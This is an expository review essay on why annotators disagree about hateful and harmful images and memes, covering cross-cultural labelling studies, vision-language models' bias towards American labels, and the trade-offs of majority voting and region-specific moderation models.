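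Vague instructions cause even careful annotators to disagree. An annotator who has to decide whether an image is "violent" may not know whether an oil painting of a battle counts. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) avoided this problem for a harmless subject by telling annotators that a toy, painted or cartoon bird counted as a bird. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) separates unclear instructions from images that contain too little information, because the remedies differ. Researchers can rewrite unclear instructions, but when an image contains too little information, they have to supply more or drop the image.

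*Is a picture of a bird a bird* (Parrish, Laszlo and Aroyo, 2023) suggests how much the wording of a question can matter. Raters first said whether a picture showed a given thing, such as a bird or a firefighter. Other raters then saw a computer's answer for 8,326 of the same pictures and said whether it was correct. The verdict changed for 35.8% of these pictures, almost always between a clear answer and no clear answer, with only 15 switching between a clear yes and a clear no. Overall agreement was 0.47 in the first task and 0.20 in the second, though the second also used different people and left out Canada.

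Missing cultural knowledge is a third source of disagreement. For *Mind the Gesture* (2025), 268 annotators from 51 countries judged whether hand gestures were offensive, and each person saw only gestures from their own part of the world. Someone from elsewhere might not know that a gesture was an insult. Annotators may also need to know about the author. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a reclaimed slur, which an annotator can't judge without knowing who wrote it.

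The last source of disagreement is a difference in values. Two people may understand a cartoon that mocks a religious leader and have read the rule, yet disagree about whether the cartoon demeans believers or criticizes a powerful man. More information won't necessarily resolve their disagreement. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a study of offensive language in which this kind of subjectivity was the main source of disagreement.

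It is hard to tell from the finished labels which of these sources caused a disagreement, but a researcher could separate them step by step. Having the same annotators label the same items again a month later would show how often they contradict themselves. The researcher could then clarify the instructions, add a note explaining the references, and measure the remaining disagreement after each change. Any disagreement left at the end probably reflects a difference in values.

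### The same 300 memes in five countries

Bui and colleagues took the memes from an English-language website where users add captions to popular templates. They chose 45 templates on 15 topics, including Islam, Mexico, feminism and transgender people. To find memes that depend on both picture and text, they kept captions that the language model Llama 3 classified as hateful when given a description of the picture, but not when given the caption alone. They removed wordplay, which translates badly, and had native speakers correct machine translations into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin.

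The 445 annotators came from the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China. Each had spent most of their life in their country and saw the memes in its language, along with a United Nations definition of hate speech. At least five people in each country judged each meme, and the majority decided that country's label.

The table shows how often the countries' labels matched. All values except the highest and lowest are calculated from the statistics that Bui and colleagues report.

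| Countries | Same label |
|---|---|
| United States and Germany | 78% |
| Germany and Mexico; Germany and China | roughly 75–78% |
| United States and Mexico; United States and China; Mexico and India; Mexico and China; India and China | about 74% on average |
| Germany and India | about 69% |
| United States and India | 67% |

Agreement between countries averaged 74% across all ten pairs. Each country labeled about half the memes hateful, so chance agreement is close to 50%. Kappa, which corrects for chance, was about 0.56 between American and German labels and about 0.34 between American and Indian labels. All five countries agreed on only 44% of the memes.

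Any two small groups of people will disagree about some memes, whatever their nationality. To allow for this, the researchers drew two random groups of five answers for each meme from all the countries combined, and repeated the draw 30,000 times. The random groups agreed on 79% of the memes on average, with a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points. Seven of the ten country pairs agreed significantly less than that, and the other three all include Germany.

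The result is good evidence that nationality matters, but it doesn't show how much of the disagreement is cultural. The random groups contained people from several countries, so cultural differences also lowered their agreement. Two groups from the same country would be a better baseline. The memes were also unusually contentious, because the researchers chose a fifth of them from those on which the first two annotators had disagreed. People would probably agree more often about ordinary memes.

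Annotators from the different countries disagreed most about memes on transgender people. Average agreement on these was 61%, and American and Chinese labels matched only 42% of the time, less often than random labels would. That figure comes from only three templates. Agreement was 69% for memes about nationalities, 75% for political issues, 77% for ethnicity and 78% for religion.

One meme is captioned "just in time for new year in cologne", and the German annotators were the only group whose majority called it hateful. On New Year's Eve 2015, people in Cologne reported about 1,200 crimes, nearly half of them sexual offences, and the events set off a dispute over Germany's refugee policy. Someone who has never heard of these events has little reason to read the caption as an attack on refugees.

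The researchers asked seven people with ties to both countries why Americans and Indians disagreed. About 54% of their explanations concerned social norms or sensitivity about minorities, which are mostly matters of value. Another 31% concerned history, politics or stereotypes that exist in only one of the countries, so those disagreements are closer to a lack of knowledge. Translation errors accounted for 5%, and ambiguity or personal preference for 10%. These explanations are informed guesses about other people's answers, and people asked to compare two cultures may be too quick to find a cultural reason.

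An earlier study of text found a similar pattern among people who share a language. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) presented CREHate, a set of 1,580 English posts labelled by 1,061 people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States. All five countries agreed on 56.2% of the posts. Pairs of countries agreed on 78.8% of posts on average, from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and Britain. The average was again significantly lower than for random groups of annotators.

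In one post, a joke about trees in Harlem compares Black people to monkeys. Annotators in every country but South Africa called it hateful, perhaps because fewer South Africans know that Harlem is a historically Black part of New York. Lee and colleagues attribute most disagreements to different readings of sarcasm and to personal bias on divisive topics. Comparing the two studies cannot establish whether pictures cause more disagreement than text, because they used different countries, languages and ways of choosing material.

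### Which country's labels the models matched

Bui and colleagues then asked five large vision-language models whether each meme was hateful. They tested every model in five languages, with and without the caption typed out in the prompt, for a total of 50 combinations. The models' answers matched the American labels best in 42 combinations and the Indian labels worst in 30. With English memes, the answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o matched 75.8% of the American labels, 72.2% of the German, 69.2% of the Mexican, 68.7% of the Chinese and 63.1% of the Indian.

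Writing the prompt in a country's own language made no significant difference to how well the models matched that country's labels. Naming the country in the prompt generally made the match slightly worse, so an operator evidently couldn't adapt these models to India by adding "in India". The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may respond better.

Bui and colleagues see a bias towards American culture, which is plausible, but other things may have contributed. The memes came from an English-language site, and Llama 3, an American model, helped to select them. American annotators also agreed with one another slightly more than annotators elsewhere, with an alpha of 0.47 compared with 0.39 in Mexico. Labels with less random variation are easier for any model to match.

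In *From Native Memes to Global Moderation*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) used existing collections in six languages, most of them made from local memes, and found that translating captions before detection lowered every model's scores. In one Arabic meme, someone complains during a lovers' quarrel, "You made me hate girls." Arabic speakers would take this as harmless exaggeration, but in English it looks like hatred of women, and the model flagged it. Translation can also cause models to miss harmful memes, for instance by removing the sarcasm from a Bengali caption.

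The researchers conclude that models converge on Western norms. The models' scores support this less directly than the researchers' examples do, because each collection had its own annotators and definition of hate. A low score on Bengali memes could therefore come from unclear labels or from a model's lack of information about Bengali culture.

### What a kappa of 0.91 shows

Annotators can agree much more closely than this about hateful memes. *AHA-MEMES* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026) describes 5,000 Arabic memes from Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest and X. Three trained Arabic-speaking annotators reached a kappa of 0.91 on whether a meme was hateful. They agreed less on the type of attack (0.75) and on whether a harmless meme was humour, sarcasm or something else (0.67). The 0.91 may not cover all 5,000 memes, because the paper describes only the test set of 1,000 as labelled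 three times.

In *UnsafeBench*, by contrast, kappa was only 0.47. Qu and colleagues reported almost the same agreement for web images (0.49) and AI-generated ones (0.46).

The Arabic annotators had a clearer question to answer, which probably explains part of the gap. They followed the definition of hate from the Hateful Memes Challenge, which covers only attacks on people for a protected characteristic. The *UnsafeBench* annotators had to consider 11 kinds of harm, from gore to spam, and could also answer that an image was impossible to judge.

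But the question can't fully explain the difference, because the challenge's annotators worked from much the same definition and reached an agreement of only 0.68. The Arabic project added bilingual guidelines with local examples and several rounds of training, after which the researchers refined the rules. Its memes may also have been easier to label, since software had first picked them out of 71,000 candidates.

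A narrow group doesn't guarantee agreement either. Three authors of the same paper annotated *UnsafeBench*, and a group can hardly be narrower than that. Still, three people can't represent the Arabic-speaking world. One meme in the collection contrasts what Kuwaitis supposedly said about Egyptian workers in 1990 and in 2020. Three Egyptians might agree about it, and so might three Kuwaitis, but the two groups might still disagree with each other.

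The high kappa is therefore good evidence that trained people can apply these guidelines consistently, but weak evidence that Arabic speakers in general would make the same judgments. Kmainasi and colleagues could test this by giving the same guidelines and training to separate groups in Egypt, Kuwait, Morocco and Lebanon. If agreement between the groups stayed near 0.9, the question would be clear across the region. If it fell while agreement within each group stayed high, the original score would partly reflect who the three annotators were.

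### Who finds generated images harmful

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on AI-generated images. Its dataset, DIVE, contains 1,000 pictures, each with the prompt that produced it. The 637 raters belonged to 30 groups of similar size, defined by gender, age and ethnicity, such as Black women aged 18 to 27. Between 20 and 30 of these groups rated each picture's harmfulness on a five-point scale.

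Agreement among the raters was only 0.24. That is low partly by design, because the researchers favoured pictures that had already divided earlier annotators.

When asked how harmful they themselves found a picture, women tended to give higher scores than men. The probability that a woman's score was higher was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. It was 0.57 for Black raters compared with White raters, and only 0.503 for the youngest compared with the oldest. These differences are too small for a rater's group to predict their answer well. When the question was how harmful others would find the picture, the probabilities fell to 0.52 for gender and 0.53 for ethnicity, so the wording of the question affects how much the choice of annotators matters.

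Small average differences can still change verdicts on particular pictures. The researchers simulated ordinary safety tests with five raters per picture. Of the 450 pictures tagged as biased, panels of Black, Latino or South Asian raters each flagged 24 to 28 that panels of everyone else would have passed.

Rastogi and colleagues also compared the diverse raters with three conventional judges: annotators trained in a safety policy, and the detectors LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma. All three passed 68% of the pictures tagged as biased, compared with 38% of the explicit ones and 35% of the violent ones. Measured against the diverse raters, they missed many more biased pictures than explicit ones. The comparison exaggerates the misses somewhat, because it used the higher of each rater's two scores. The researchers didn't record the policy annotators' backgrounds, so the gap could come from those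 annotators' training or from their backgrounds.

Some developers want to replace diverse raters with a language model that imitates them. Rastogi and colleagues tried this with a small version of Google's Gemma. Its scores correlated with people's ratings at about 0.02 when the prompt gave no demographic details and about 0.23 when it did, which is still far too low to replace human raters.

### Artistic style, nudity and religion

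None of these studies isolates the effect of artistic style on disagreement about harm. That would require showing people the same scene as a photograph, a painting and a cartoon, and no one appears to have done this across several countries.

The nearest evidence comes from an experiment by Parrish and colleagues, in which raters gave no clear verdict when simply asked whether one artistic picture showed a bird. When told that a computer had said it did not, most raters disagreed with the computer, and 79% gave artistic depiction as a reason for its mistake. Overall, at least a quarter of raters blamed style for only 59 of the 4,671 pictures that one or more models had got wrong. These raters were judging what pictures showed, and people who agree that a painting shows a corpse may still disagree about whether it is too gruesome.

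In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) analysed 5,372 of the DIVE raters' comments. One rater thought a picture was less scary than the request that produced it because it resembled a video game figurine. But departures from realism could also disturb raters, who often described distorted faces as frightening. One took a distortion as a sign of pain. A picture of a man asleep under red paint struck 28 people as violent, although the request had specified paint. These remarks suggest that stylization could make a picture seem more or less harmful, but they come from different pictures and can't show how large the effect is.

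The same comments suggest that nudity is especially divisive. It often outweighed other concerns, such as stereotypes. Comments about purity, a moral concern linked to disgust, were more common for requests with words like "naked" and "religious". Raters agreed slightly less about the pictures that received these comments. However, the study grouped raters by ethnicity rather than by country, and most of the pictures were not works of art.

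In Multi3Hate, annotators from different countries agreed more about religious memes than about memes on any other subject. Those memes concern insults to Christians, Muslims and Jews, so the results don't show how people would judge a caricature of a priest or a respectful painting of a prophet, which can offend some believers just by existing.

*CuRSE-Bench* (2026) covers culture-specific harms in six regions, but its judges were models instructed to play people from those regions. Each simulated judge scored harms from its own region higher than the other judges did, by 0.58 to 1.35 points out of 10. Given how poorly Gemma imitated the DIVE raters, these scores are better evidence of how the models represent cultures than of the cultures themselves.

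The restyled scenes proposed earlier for testing detectors could also be used to test directly whether style adds to cultural disagreement. Researchers would randomly assign people in each country to see one version of each scene, so that nobody compared the painting with the photograph. If Indians and Germans disagreed more about the painted nude than about the photographed one, style would be adding to the cultural difference. The instructions would have to state whether art is exempt from the rule, or the experiment would mostly measure what people assume about the exemption.

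### Majority vote

A majority vote gives every image one label and removes many careless mistakes, but it also removes minority views. Suppose only the 20% of annotators who belong to a certain group recognize a caricature as an attack on them. A majority of a random panel of five will call it hateful only about 6% of the time. If Bui and colleagues had given each country one vote, four countries would have outvoted the fifth on the Cologne meme.

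OpenAI's account of its text moderation, *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022), acknowledges that majority votes can conflict with preserving minority opinions, and that much of the company's data came from an American context. However, some annotators disagree with the majority because they misread the caption, so not every dissenting answer reflects an overlooked insight.

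### Keeping the distribution of answers

Researchers can instead keep all the answers and train a detector to predict what share of annotators will choose each one. A platform could then remove an image that 95% of annotators would call hateful, and send one that 55% would call hateful to a reviewer. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) found that posts on which annotators disagreed still helped to train detectors of offensive language.

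The drawback of training a detector on split votes is that they don't show why annotators disagreed. A 60–40 split may come from a moral dispute, a vague rule or an allusion that 40% of people missed, and the detector will learn to reproduce the split in each case. The platform also still has to choose a threshold for removal, and removing whatever 50% of people would call hateful amounts to majority rule.

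Good estimates of the split are also expensive. The DIVE raters received $22.50 each, or at least $14 per picture, while the Arabic memes cost about 80 cents each.

### Separate models or rules for each region

A platform could also train a separate detector on each country's labels. Bui and colleagues tried this with a small model, Qwen2-VL-7B. The table shows the percentage of each country's labels that the model matched, depending on whose labels it had learned from.

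| Trained on labels from | US | Germany | Mexico | India | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 67.4 | 67.2 | 68.2 | 62.3 | 65.3 |
| US | 71.5 | 69.8 | 70.9 | 65.9 | 66.9 |
| Germany | 70.1 | 74.1 | 71.9 | 67.5 | 70.9 |
| Mexico | 69.2 | 73.2 | 72.3 | 68.1 | 70.4 |
| India | 69.5 | 72.1 | 71.0 | 69.4 | 71.8 |
| China | 70.1 | 72.3 | 70.2 | 68.8 | 71.9 |

The model matched each country's labels best when trained on that country's own labels, but the margin was small. It matched 69.4% of Indian labels after training on Indian labels and 68.8% after training on Chinese ones, a difference of about two memes. Training on any country's labels produced most of the improvement. With only 300 memes, the experiment is too small to show whether a separate model for each country is worthwhile.

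Wang, Ren and colleagues recommend training small models on local memes, so they can learn slang and allusions, and combining them with a large general model. In their tests, detectors trained on one language did badly on distant ones, so a local model needs the general one as a backup.

A more serious objection to local labels is that they can teach a detector local prejudice. If most people in a country despise a minority, its annotators may see nothing wrong with a cartoon of that minority as rats. A detector trained on their labels would leave the cartoon up where it is most dangerous. It might also remove sympathetic pictures of the minority because the majority finds them offensive.

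The annotators may not represent their own country. All 103 German annotators in Multi3Hate were White. The memes' topics included Islam and Judaism, but none of the German annotators was Muslim, and none of the 445 annotators across all countries gave Judaism as their religion. A detector trained on the German labels would leave out the views of many of the Germans whom the memes attack.

A platform could limit this risk by using local people's knowledge without letting a local majority set the rules. Annotators in each country could explain what a gesture, phrase or caricature means there and whom it attacks. The platform would then apply the same protection against hatred everywhere. Its rules on nudity could still vary by region, since a warning screen that suits local taste does much less damage than leaving up a call to attack a minority.

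This division doesn't remove the problem of values, because the people at company headquarters who write the common rule have prejudices too. The platform can at least publish the rule and include members of the groups it protects among the annotators. It can also report the detector's errors measured separately against each group's labels, so that people outside the company can see which group's judgments the detector matches most closely.
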